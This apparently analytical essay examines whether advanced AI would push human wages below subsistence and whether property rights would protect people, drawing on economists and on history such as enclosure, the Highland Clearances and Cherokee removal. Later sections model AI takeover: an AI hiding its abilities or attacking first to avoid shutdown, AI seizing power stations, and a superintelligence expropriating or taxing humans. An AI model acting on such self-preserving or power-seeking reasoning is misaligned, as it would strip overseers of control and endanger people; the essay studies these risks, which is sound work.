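A full-time American worker now earns enough in a year to rent nearly 400 acres of cropland, and an acre or two can feed a person. If AI made the workforce a thousand times larger, a year's pay from the same job would rent less than half an acre.

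The equation probably exaggerates how soon this would happen. It assumes that land's share of income stays constant, but farmland's share has fallen greatly in rich countries since 1800. Data centres also occupy very little land now. The equation better fits a later stage, when AI has filled the deserts and is bidding for farmland.

Barnett also expects technical progress to keep wages up for many years, including some after AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down.

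Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a lower limit on wages, because when pay fell below subsistence, workers died and the survivors could charge more. With AGI, wages can keep falling to the cost of running an AI worker, which may be far less than a person needs to live.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These figures are his own judgements rather than results of the equation, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people and employers who don't yet trust AI to manage things. He is more optimistic about people's welfare than about their wages, since they might live on investments, benefits or charity.

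### Wages tied to the price of computing power

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, bases his argument on computing power instead of land. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. Every kind of work then requires some amount of computing power. For physical work, that amount includes the energy used. For a therapist's work, it includes whatever extra computing would make up for the missing human touch.

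Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work probably includes energy supply, logistics and science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics.

AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If people kept one kind to themselves, it would hold back the whole economy as AI produced more of everything else, and its price would rise until automating it became profitable. People can still do bottleneck work too, and they may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

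From then on, human work is worth as much as the computing power it saves. If AI can repair a boiler with $30 of computing power, a plumber can charge up to $30 for the job. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to do their work with AI, because at a higher wage someone would automate that work too.

Under these conditions, wages can hold steady while labour's share of income falls toward zero. If the world's computers had exactly the computing power needed to replace every worker, workers would receive half of all income. If that computing power then grew a thousandfold, their share would fall to about 0.1 percent, although each worker might earn as much as before.

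That point could be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. By these estimates, the computers were equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The comparison is crude, because AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

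Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. But the zone would need farms, houses and power stations, and he acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce inputs. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though that helps only workers who own land.

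Some workers would earn less even if the average wage rose. Wages adjust gradually when a shortage of computing power holds automation back, but each breakthrough can cause a sudden fall when computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software. People who do the last unautomated task in their field earn a premium because AI can't do it, and they lose that premium as soon as it can.

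The plumber's limit could also fall. If engineers find a way to repair the boiler with $3 of computing power, the plumber can charge no more than $3. Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop, but he doesn't estimate what each job will cost when they do. Wages could therefore stay positive, as he concludes, and still be too low to live on.

### Scarce chips

The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If computing power is limited, the AI should do the engineering and leave the medical work to the human, even though it is five times as productive as a doctor.

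Readers objected that computing power would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that the result would hold however abundant computing power became, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable things for AI to do.

This reply is doubtful. Engineering may start out worth $2,000 an hour, but the best projects are done first, so the value of further engineering falls as AI does more of it. Once that value drops below $1,000 an hour, AI moves into medicine as well, and the human doctor has to compete with it. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing power settles at a fixed level, so wages stop rising even though the economy continues to grow.

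The evidence from computing prices is mixed so far. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell observed that Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, also means that the value of a computation has halved every 18 months. People have been running out of valuable uses for computing almost as fast as engineers have made chips cheaper. But Patel noted that the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, because better models have made computing power more useful. Wages would hold up better if the H100's rising rental price turned out to be typical.

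Steve Newman answered Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, arguing that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions it was designed for. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

Smith's example also omits the time and effort of working with people. AI systems that think thousands of times faster than a human colleague would have to wait for that colleague, explain the task and check the result. Human help might not be worth this trouble even if it were free, just as few factories would let a seven-year-old work unpaid on the production line. Trammell similarly said in Patel's interview that a person who does a tenth of a job more slowly or less reliably than AI does the rest can spoil the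 whole product.

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that people are safe only if something limits AI but not them. A chip shortage would do this, as would a law restricting how much land and energy data centres can use. Without such a limit, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to step in before that happens.

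For now, Smith's condition roughly holds, because memory chips are scarcer than farmland and, in most places, scarcer than electricity. He notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which could keep chips scarce for a long time. But AI companies are spending heavily to end the shortage, and the more they succeed, the more they will compete with people for power and land.

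### Services that people want from people

Wages could also stay high because customers want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, in which the human is part of the product. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. These fields already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

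Imas bases the forecast on farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. Machines made food cheap, and people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If AI makes manufactured goods cheap in the same way, people may spend more on one another's time.

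Imas and Graelin Mandel tested part of this idea by having people bid for art prints. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but of AI-made work by only 21 percent. People therefore valued exclusivity more in human work, but the experiment didn't measure how much of their income they would spend on it. The preference also may not extend from art to services such as tax preparation.

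Trammell objects that new inventions compete for the same money. People today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and at any given time the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet performers receive only a tiny share of total spending, because people have found so many other things to buy. An economist in medieval Mongolia might have wrongly predicted that once people had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers.

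Imas accepts that labour's overall share of income may fall and claims only that it won't reach zero. That is plausible, but the people who buy human services need an income too. If people earned money only from one another and spent 40 percent of it on goods from automated factories, every $100 circulating among them would fall to $60 after one round of spending and $36 after two. Human services can support a population only if money keeps coming back from the machine economy through wages, dividends or taxes.

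### What happened to horses

Pessimists often point to horses, which lost their jobs even though they had a comparative advantage in something. The economist Wassily Leontief warned that the same might happen to workers. His warning seemed plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but unemployment has mostly been far lower since.

For more than a century, new technology created work for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but canals carried so much more freight that horses remained in demand. Railways cut the number of stagecoaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

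Petrol engines replaced horses in one task after another. Early tractors were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes later improvements, including a tractor in 1924 that could work among crops and rubber tyres in 1932 that made tractors better at hauling. Farmers still adopted tractors slowly, partly because many were reluctant to borrow to buy one, according to Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power* (2026).

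| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Over 24 million | About 91% |
| 1918 | 26.7 million | 100% |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 96% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 72% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 54% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 29% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 11% |

The 1910 figure comes from *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* and the peak from Olmstead and Rhode. The figures from 1920 to 1950 come from Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, and the last is a census count in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*. The number of animals on farms did not fall to half its peak until 1943, about 40 years after the first petrol tractors. Off the farm, the number of horses fell much faster, from 2.13 million in 1920 to about 380,000 in 1925.

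The number of horses on farms fell slowly partly because horses live a long time. A farmer with a healthy horse might as well keep using it, but could buy a tractor when the horse needed replacing. Olmstead and Rhode therefore conclude, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, that the real switch to tractors came much earlier than the number of animals suggests. Firms that keep experienced staff but hire fewer beginners, as some American and French employers now do, may similarly be further along in switching to AI than their total employment indicates.

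Many of the remaining horses had little to do. Csorba found that about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work in 1956, but two thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days that year. Slaughterhouses took 6 percent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940. By 1956 they took 49 percent, mostly for dog and cat food.

Tractors also freed a lot of land. Each year, a farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland. In 1915, American farmers used about 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, including those in cities and mines. By 1960 they used 5 million, and most of the freed cropland produced food and fibre for people. Farmers also switched most of another 80 million acres of pasture to cattle.

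Tractors replaced horses even though feed became cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which probably slowed the decline in horse numbers, but stables still cost money, and looking after the animals took hundreds of millions of hours of work a year. The value of a horse's work fell further than the cost of its upkeep. Similarly, AI could make food cheaper and still leave people unable to earn enough to buy it.

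### Are people like horses?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues that people are in a much better position. He points out that labour has received about 50 to 60 percent of income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over most of the tasks people did in 1800. Low-skilled workers have also faced growing competition from people who are better than they are at everything, and have become richer by trading with them.

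Both observations come from economies in which people were still indispensable. Trammell notes that nothing has yet been automated from start to finish. Even for American computers and electronics, labour receives about half the value once one counts all the suppliers' work. It also takes about 20 years to raise and train a skilled worker, but only minutes to start another copy of an AI system if the hardware is available.

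Tabarrok gives three reasons why horses are a poor guide to people's prospects. One is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He defines a perfect substitute as something that replaces the same number of workers in every task. If AI were worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, people could specialise in economics and produce more than before. He grants that they might still earn less, since the price of economic advice could fall by more than their output rose.

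Critics reply that a buyer cares only about who is cheaper at the task at hand, not whether the ratio is the same in every task. If a person's body needs 100 watts and an AI system runs on 10, the person's energy could power ten AI systems that do the work of 20 economists. Engines weren't perfect substitutes for horses either. Early tractors couldn't weed, and even modern ones can't heal themselves or reproduce. Imperfect substitution delayed the replacement of horses, and it would probably delay the replacement of people, but horses were still replaced once engineers had worked through the remaining tasks.

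Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer can drive a tractor and produce far more than before. That ability explains much of the rise in wages since 1800, but it will help workers less if investors can choose between a machine that assists a worker and one that needs no worker. If the second kind improves much faster, investors will mostly buy that one, and people will have to work with outdated tools.

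Tabarrok's last reason is that people own the AI and will spend some of what it earns on things other people make. Horses owned nothing, and the savings from tractors went to food buyers and farm owners, who had little use for more horses. This is probably his strongest argument, but it relies more on people's property than on their labour. Someone with no shares depends on what shareholders choose to buy, and the argument fails if AI starts keeping its own earnings.

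Tabarrok doesn't consider his argument proof. He would worry about robots with roughly human intelligence that were just cheap enough to replace people but too expensive to make society much richer. Trammell thinks the window for that outcome is narrow, because AI good enough to replace that many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

### What happened to displaced workers

Tractors displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers. Unlike the horses, which were left without work, many of the people who left the land moved into factories, shops and offices, mainly because they could learn to do other jobs.

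Retraining didn't help Britain's hand-loom weavers nearly as much. In the late 18th century, spinning machines made yarn cheap and increased demand for weavers, just as railways later increased demand for horses. Weaving cotton was easy to learn, and many people took it up. Typical earnings fell from roughly 20 shillings a week around 1805 to about 8 in 1820, when Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers and only about 14,000 power looms. By 1833 there were around 100,000 power looms, and weavers earned about 6 shillings a week. Food prices had also fallen, but by much less.

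Crowding therefore caused much of the fall in weavers' wages before machines took over, and the machines then made a recovery impossible. Most weavers stayed at their looms and worked longer hours for less pay, so a count of jobs would not have shown the problem for years. Factory owners mainly hired women and teenagers to mind the power looms, so the new jobs often went to weavers' children. By 1850 only about 40,000 hand-loom weavers remained in the cotton trade. About 45 years, a whole working life, passed between the peak in wages and the near disappearance of the job.

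American telephone operators lost their jobs more abruptly, one city at a time. Mechanical switching existed by the 1890s, but the telephone company AT&T began installing it on a large scale only around 1920. By 1940 it served more than half of the network. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times and found that young women who entered the labour market after the change were as likely to have a job as before, because offices, restaurants and other employers hired more of them. But ten years after a city switched, those who had been operators there were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paid occupation than operators in cities that had not switched.

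In Patel's interview, Imas worried that AI might cause this kind of slow loss in many occupations at once. Governments respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment, but people who drift into worse-paid jobs over 20 years attract much less attention.

New kinds of work absorbed many of the people earlier machines displaced. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) traced job titles through American census records and found that about 60 percent of people employed in 2018 had jobs of a kind that had appeared since 1940, such as wind-turbine technician or mental-health counsellor. By comparing patents with job descriptions, they also found that new work tends to appear where inventions help people do more. Inventions that take over people's tasks reduce the demand for labour. This effect has grown stronger since 1980, but the benefit from inventions that help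 people has not.

Sixty percent in 78 years is less than one percentage point of employment a year. New work could appear faster in an economy transformed by AI, but people would still need time to find out about it, train for it and perhaps move house. Meanwhile, the range of tasks AI can do is growing from month to month.

People also have to be the cheapest way to do the new work. The first companies to build wind turbines had to train human technicians because no machine could learn the job. Advanced AI might learn a new occupation before the first human applicants finished training. If that became normal, the children of displaced workers would have no better prospects than their parents, and families would depend on what they owned or what governments gave them.

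## Have property rights protected people whose resources a stronger group wanted?

Families whose work no longer pays can live on rent, dividends or pensions, as long as nobody takes the property that provides this income. The economist Robin Hanson expects advanced AI systems to leave most of that property alone, because they would need property rights and contracts to deal with one another, and the same law could protect people. He compares people to someone choosing a country to retire to, who needs law-abiding neighbours more than like-minded ones. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that older generations could pay younger ones to stay loyal. He considers such contracts easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of building AI systems with good values that people can prove will last through every later generation.

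Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, illustrates the argument with Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear the same treatment and stop investing. As an example of what happens when a state does confiscate property, he cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state seized industry and requisitioned crops. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation explains only part of the collapse.

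Even if Hanson is right, many people own too little to live on. The poorest half of humanity holds about 2 percent of the world's household wealth and would depend on governments to tax the rest.

*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that people's property would not be safe. It grants Hanson's assumption that AI will advance gradually and peacefully, but expects biological people to become a less and less profitable use of resources. Once the gain in efficiency from putting those resources to other uses is large enough, "property rights get trampled", as when farmers displaced nomads and English landlords enclosed the commons. The post also doubts that robbing people would make AI systems worry about being robbed next. A backward AI, unlike a human body, can copy a better one's improvements, so AI systems would gain much less by robbing one another than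 by robbing people.

### Enclosure in England

In 1750, the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay for the Hoover Institution. Villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields, and many grazed a cow or gathered fuel on the common. Enclosure replaced these overlapping rights with separate private plots.

Early enclosures often happened by agreement. According to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, Parliament later allowed the owners of three quarters of an area's land, measured by value, to petition for an act that overrode everyone else. One large landlord could therefore outvote dozens of smallholders. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts covering 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of England.

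The enclosure acts were compulsory, but they compensated people with recognised rights. Commissioners gave each owner a single plot in exchange for strips and grazing rights. Cottagers who had used the common by custom often received nothing. Losing the grazing was serious, because the economic historian Jane Humphries estimated that one cow could be worth about half a labourer's wages.

Even owners who received a plot at enclosure had to fence it, and a square one-acre plot needs ten times as much fence per acre as a square hundred-acre one. Some couldn't borrow the money for fencing and sold their land. In Northamptonshire, the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in parishes that were enclosed and didn't change in those that stayed open, according to a Cato Institute research brief.

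Enclosure made farming more productive, but researchers disagree about how much. *The economic effects of the English Parliamentary enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2022) finds that it raised both yields and inequality across England. The paper cites the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who in 1808 compared two neighbouring places with the same soil, separated only by a hedge, and found wheat yields 50 percent higher on the enclosed side. Other researchers think the efficiency gain was small. Rents often doubled after enclosure, and the economic historian Robert Allen concluded that most of the increase was income transferred from farmers to landlords. If so, a stronger group can find taking resources worthwhile even when it wouldn't use them much more efficiently.

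The landlords also took common land for more than a century without making their own estates less secure. That supports the LessWrong post's claim that the strong can draw a stable line between themselves and the people they take from. But the people who lost access to the land mostly lost income and independence, not their lives, and England's population roughly doubled between 1750 and 1830.

### The Highland Clearances

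In the Scottish Highlands, families had a customary right to live on their clan's land, but the courts recognised only the landlord's title. Most tenants had a one-year lease or none. When sheep farmers offered much higher rents, landlords could usually evict the tenants legally and pay them nothing.

Between 1807 and 1821, agents of the Countess of Sutherland moved between 6,000 and 10,000 people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where the estate expected them to fish. The agents burned roof timbers to stop families from returning. One of them, Patrick Sellar, had leased some of the emptied land for his own sheep. He stood trial in 1816 over deaths during the evictions, and the jury acquitted him.

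On the west coast and in the Hebrides, landlords at first wanted to keep their tenants, who burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used in soap and glass. Landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. Kelp sold for about £20 a ton around 1810, but by 1828 cheaper substitutes had driven the price below £4. Landlords on many of the same estates then encouraged people to leave, and between 1848 and 1851 one of them, John Gordon of Cluny, shipped nearly 3,000 of his tenants to Canada.

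The Clearances show what can happen to people who live on someone else's land when their labour loses its value. They were not a failure of property rights, because the law protected the landlords' property throughout. The small tenants, called crofters, gained protection only after rent strikes and riots in the early 1880s and an electoral reform that gave many of them the vote. An 1886 act gave them secure tenure and let a commission set fair rents.

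### Nomads, settlers and treaties

Farmland feeds far more people per hectare than pasture, so for thousands of years farmers had much to gain from taking the Eurasian steppe. Herders kept most of it because their cavalry made them hard to fight. In 1005, China's Song dynasty agreed to pay the Khitan, whose empire had begun on the steppe, 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year. Firearms, forts and railways later made the steppe much easier to take, and more than a million peasants settled on Kazakh grazing land between the 1890s and 1916. A large efficiency gain was therefore not enough to displace the herders until their land became easier to take.

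The United States took Native American land through purchase, pressure and force. It ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871. It had good reason to bargain in the early years. In 1791, a Native alliance killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle in Ohio. But the country's population grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 12.9 million in 1830 and 76 million in 1900, when the census counted only about 237,000 Native Americans.

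The Cherokee are the hardest case for Hanson's argument. They had treaties, farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia wanted their land for cotton, and prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

In 1835, a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty giving up the nation's remaining land in the east for $5 million. Cherokee leaders sent Congress a petition against the treaty with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. Soldiers rounded up most of the nation in 1838. Of about 16,000 people forced west, perhaps 4,000 died.

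An 1868 treaty likewise promised the Black Hills to the Sioux and required the consent of three quarters of their adult men for any sale. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress took the hills in 1877 with signatures from only about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land.

Much of the later loss happened through private property law. From 1887, Congress divided reservations into individual plots and sold "surplus" land. Many owners lost their plots through debt, unpaid taxes or sales. Tribal holdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

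Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was irrational because it made other nations distrust American offers and led to costlier wars. That may be true for the country as a whole, but settlers received the land while federal taxpayers paid for the army. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that the country increasingly fought for land instead of buying it once it had a larger standing army. A group of AI systems, or their owners, might similarly gain from a seizure that harmed everyone else.

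Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. By 1830 the island had about 24,000 colonists and a million sheep, and a few years later the camp where the colonial government had sent the survivors held only about 200 Aboriginal people. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, had negotiated with the survivors in the early 1830s and persuaded most of them to leave by making promises that the colony did not keep, although Assadi says the British had no authorities to negotiate with.

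### Weak groups that kept what they had

Retired people do little paid work and could not defeat younger adults in a fight, but they have kept large incomes. US Social Security pays out about $1.5 trillion a year, mostly to retirees. Younger adults have reasons not to take this money, because retirees vote, their children would otherwise have to support them, and most workers expect to retire. AI systems might have none of these reasons.

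Even pensioners can lose their savings without confiscation. German savers still held their bonds in November 1923, but inflation had made the bonds worthless. AI systems with political influence could likewise leave owners' legal title intact but tax land so heavily that only its most productive user could afford to keep it.

Small states have also survived beside large ones. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. But this safety is fairly recent. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, although few have disappeared since 1945. Conquering a rich small country can also gain an invader little, because much of the country's income depends on skilled people who might flee, whereas land, metal ore and sunlight keep their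 value when the owners are gone.

Alaska's Native peoples did much better in 1971 than the Cherokee had in the 1830s. Oil companies had found a huge field in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline, but the government had frozen transfers of land that Native groups claimed. Congress settled the claims by giving the groups 44 million acres, about a ninth of the state, and $962.5 million. In return, they surrendered their claims to the rest of Alaska.

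| Group | Legal standing | Powerful allies | Cost of taking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English cottagers | Custom, often without title | Few | Low | Many lost grazing without compensation |
| Highland tenants before 1886 | Short leases or none | Few | Low | Eviction |
| Cherokee, 1830s | Treaties and a Supreme Court ruling | Nearly half the House of Representatives | Low for settlers | Removal |
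| Alaska Natives, 1971 | Untested claims | Courts, officials and some in Congress | A stalled pipeline | Land and money for part of their claim |
| American pensioners | Laws and contracts | Their families and most workers | Lost elections | Income largely kept |
| Kuwait, 1990 | International recognition | The American-led coalition | Defeat in war | Restored |

The Cherokee had a stronger legal position than the Alaska Natives, but nobody would enforce it. Legal standing seems to help mainly when someone powerful would lose something by ignoring it. Humans now write the laws, own almost everything and control the police and armies, so their position is far better than that of any group that lost its land. That advantage would shrink if AI systems took over the work of courts, police and soldiers.

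### Why a fast shift in power makes promises hard to trust

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Suppose a war between two equally strong sides would destroy 20 percent of what they were fighting over. Each side could expect half of the rest, or 40 percent of the original. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both than war.

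Such a deal can fail if one side is gaining power quickly. Suppose people and AI dispute a resource that yields 100 units in each of two periods. A war in the first period would destroy a fifth of the yield in both periods and give the remaining 160 units to the winner. If people have a 70 percent chance of winning, they can expect 112 units from fighting (0.7 × 160), and AI can expect 48. A peaceful split of 130 units for people and 70 for AI would leave both better off than fighting.

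Now suppose that people's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent by the second period. AI will then have to offer them only the 8 units they could expect from fighting (0.1 × 80). Even if people kept all 100 units in the first period, they would get only 108 in total. They would do better to fight now, even though war wastes 40 units.

| People's chance of winning in the second period | Most they can count on from peace | Expected gain from fighting now |
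|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 112 |
| 30% | 124 | 112 |
| 10% | 108 | 112 |

AI could promise 20 units in the second period instead of 8, and both sides would gain if people believed the promise. But once AI was stronger, nothing would make it keep its word. The American government was in a similar position when it made its early treaties.

A longer future makes the problem worse. With ten periods instead of two, people could expect 560 units from fighting immediately. Peace would be better only if their chance of winning was still at least 64 percent in the next period, so a drop of more than six percentage points would cause a war.

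This is one reason to think the early period could be dangerous. People who expected AI to overtake them would have an incentive to shut it down while they could, and an AI system that foresaw this would have an incentive to hide its abilities or attack first. The example exaggerates the danger because it treats each side as a single decision-maker. In practice, many people would profit from AI's growth and oppose an attack on it. For now, people can also shut down a model easily, without a war.

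### Giving AI systems property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose a legal way out of this conflict. They consider AI systems that have their own goals and could do great damage, but could also lose a fight. Current law lets a company delete or retrain such a system whenever it likes, so the system has little to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein model this situation with illustrative payoffs.

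| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. If the other side stays peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

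Giving AI systems a legal right not to be deleted would probably not solve the problem. The right would burden people and benefit them little, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it. A peace treaty would not work either, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade earns each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001 units, slightly more than it could gain from a successful attack. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. For instance, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today.

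The result depends on trade staying valuable. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total would never exceed 3,000 units, and attacking would remain tempting. The gains from trade also accumulate in the model while an attacker gains only once, even though a successful attacker could use the captured land and power stations for centuries.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal stops working if people have nothing left to sell. Like Noah Smith, they expect a shortage of chips to keep human work valuable for a long time. They concede that if AI is short of energy instead, it would do best to seize the world's power stations and let people starve.

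Rights could also make AI more dangerous by letting it grow rich. Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts conflict anyway if AI has no rights. They would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and would deny them broad privacy and the freedom to copy themselves. They also suggest a mechanism to cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked, so that it would gain less by winning. Even with rights, both sides would attack if each expected the other to.

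AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether companies would still find it profitable to build AI systems that had rights. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks they would if they trained systems that wanted to pay back the cost of creating them. He believes this would give companies a stronger reason to make AI share people's goals.

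Rights for AI might also replace direct conflict with competition for resources. An AI system that could own property could lawfully outbid a farmer for land or a town for electricity. People who already owned land might become rich, while tenants could be displaced, as the Highlanders were. To protect tenants, governments would have to either limit what AI may buy or share out the rents.

Assadi's version doesn't require people to have any useful work to sell. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked him why AI systems would protect owners who produced nothing, when they could protect only the useful ones. Assadi answered that every AI system would expect to become obsolete one day and would not want a rule that then allowed others to rob it. Filan replied that AI systems might be upgraded instead of replaced.

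Enclosure and the dispossession of Native Americans are both evidence against Assadi's argument here. Workers have a reason to protect pensioners' savings because they expect to become pensioners themselves. Landlords and settlers had no such reason to protect the property of cottagers and the Cherokee, since they did not expect to end up in the same position. People would therefore be safer among many kinds of AI that regularly became obsolete and kept their savings than among a few systems that never retired.

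### A superintelligence that wants what people produce

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would restrain a superintelligence that cared nothing for people and wanted the zinc they produced. It would buy the zinc if governments could punish theft severely enough. If it was too strong to punish but had rivals, it would take only part of people's output, because they could otherwise move to a rival's territory.

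If people couldn't escape, Thompson still expects a patient superintelligence to tax them lightly enough that they kept working. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, s what it can take in each later period from people who have stopped making an effort, and T what it gains in each period from taxation. If δ is the value it places on a unit of income one period from now compared with a unit today, it prefers taxation when

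δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, taxation is better for the superintelligence when δ is at least 0.74, meaning it values next year's income at 74 percent or more of this year's. Thompson thinks a system that can be backed up indefinitely would probably be that patient. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

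This conclusion holds only if human output is the most valuable thing the superintelligence can get from people's land. If it could remove the people and earn 60 a period by using the land itself, s would be 60. Taking everything would then yield 100 followed by 60 a period, compared with 30 a period from taxation, so it would be the better choice at any level of patience, and a more patient superintelligence would gain more from it. Many Highland landlords were patient too, since their families expected to hold the land for generations, but they evicted tenants because sheep farming brought in more rent.

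Thompson also considers a superintelligence that has only one chance to take people's zinc. People could then produce only enough for themselves unless it paid in advance for more, since it can't steal zinc they haven't produced. He adapts this from research on west central Africa before colonial rule, where villagers kept little worth stealing and travelling traders traded with them on credit. The tactic works when the stronger party wants something people have yet to make, but it would not have saved the Black Hills, where the gold was already in the ground.

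## Would AI's dependence on people protect them?

Thompson's superintelligence can't steal zinc that people have not yet produced, and present AI similarly depends on people for chips and repairs. An AI system that seized a chip factory would still need engineers to run it. Since the 19th century, some writers have hoped that this kind of dependence would make machines treat people well.

### Butler's sheep and the worried bees

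In his 1863 letter to The Press, Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Farmers look after their animals because they need them, and machines would likewise need people to build, fuel and mend them and to turn broken ones into new ones. Butler thought people would probably live better as the machines' domestic animals than they did at the time.

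Butler thought machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought this was a long way off, but he expected people to work towards it because they would profit from it.

Farm animals are a mixed precedent, since people depend on them but give meat chickens short lives. Butler pointed out that machines can't eat people, but AI's dependence on people as a group still would not guarantee good treatment for any one person.

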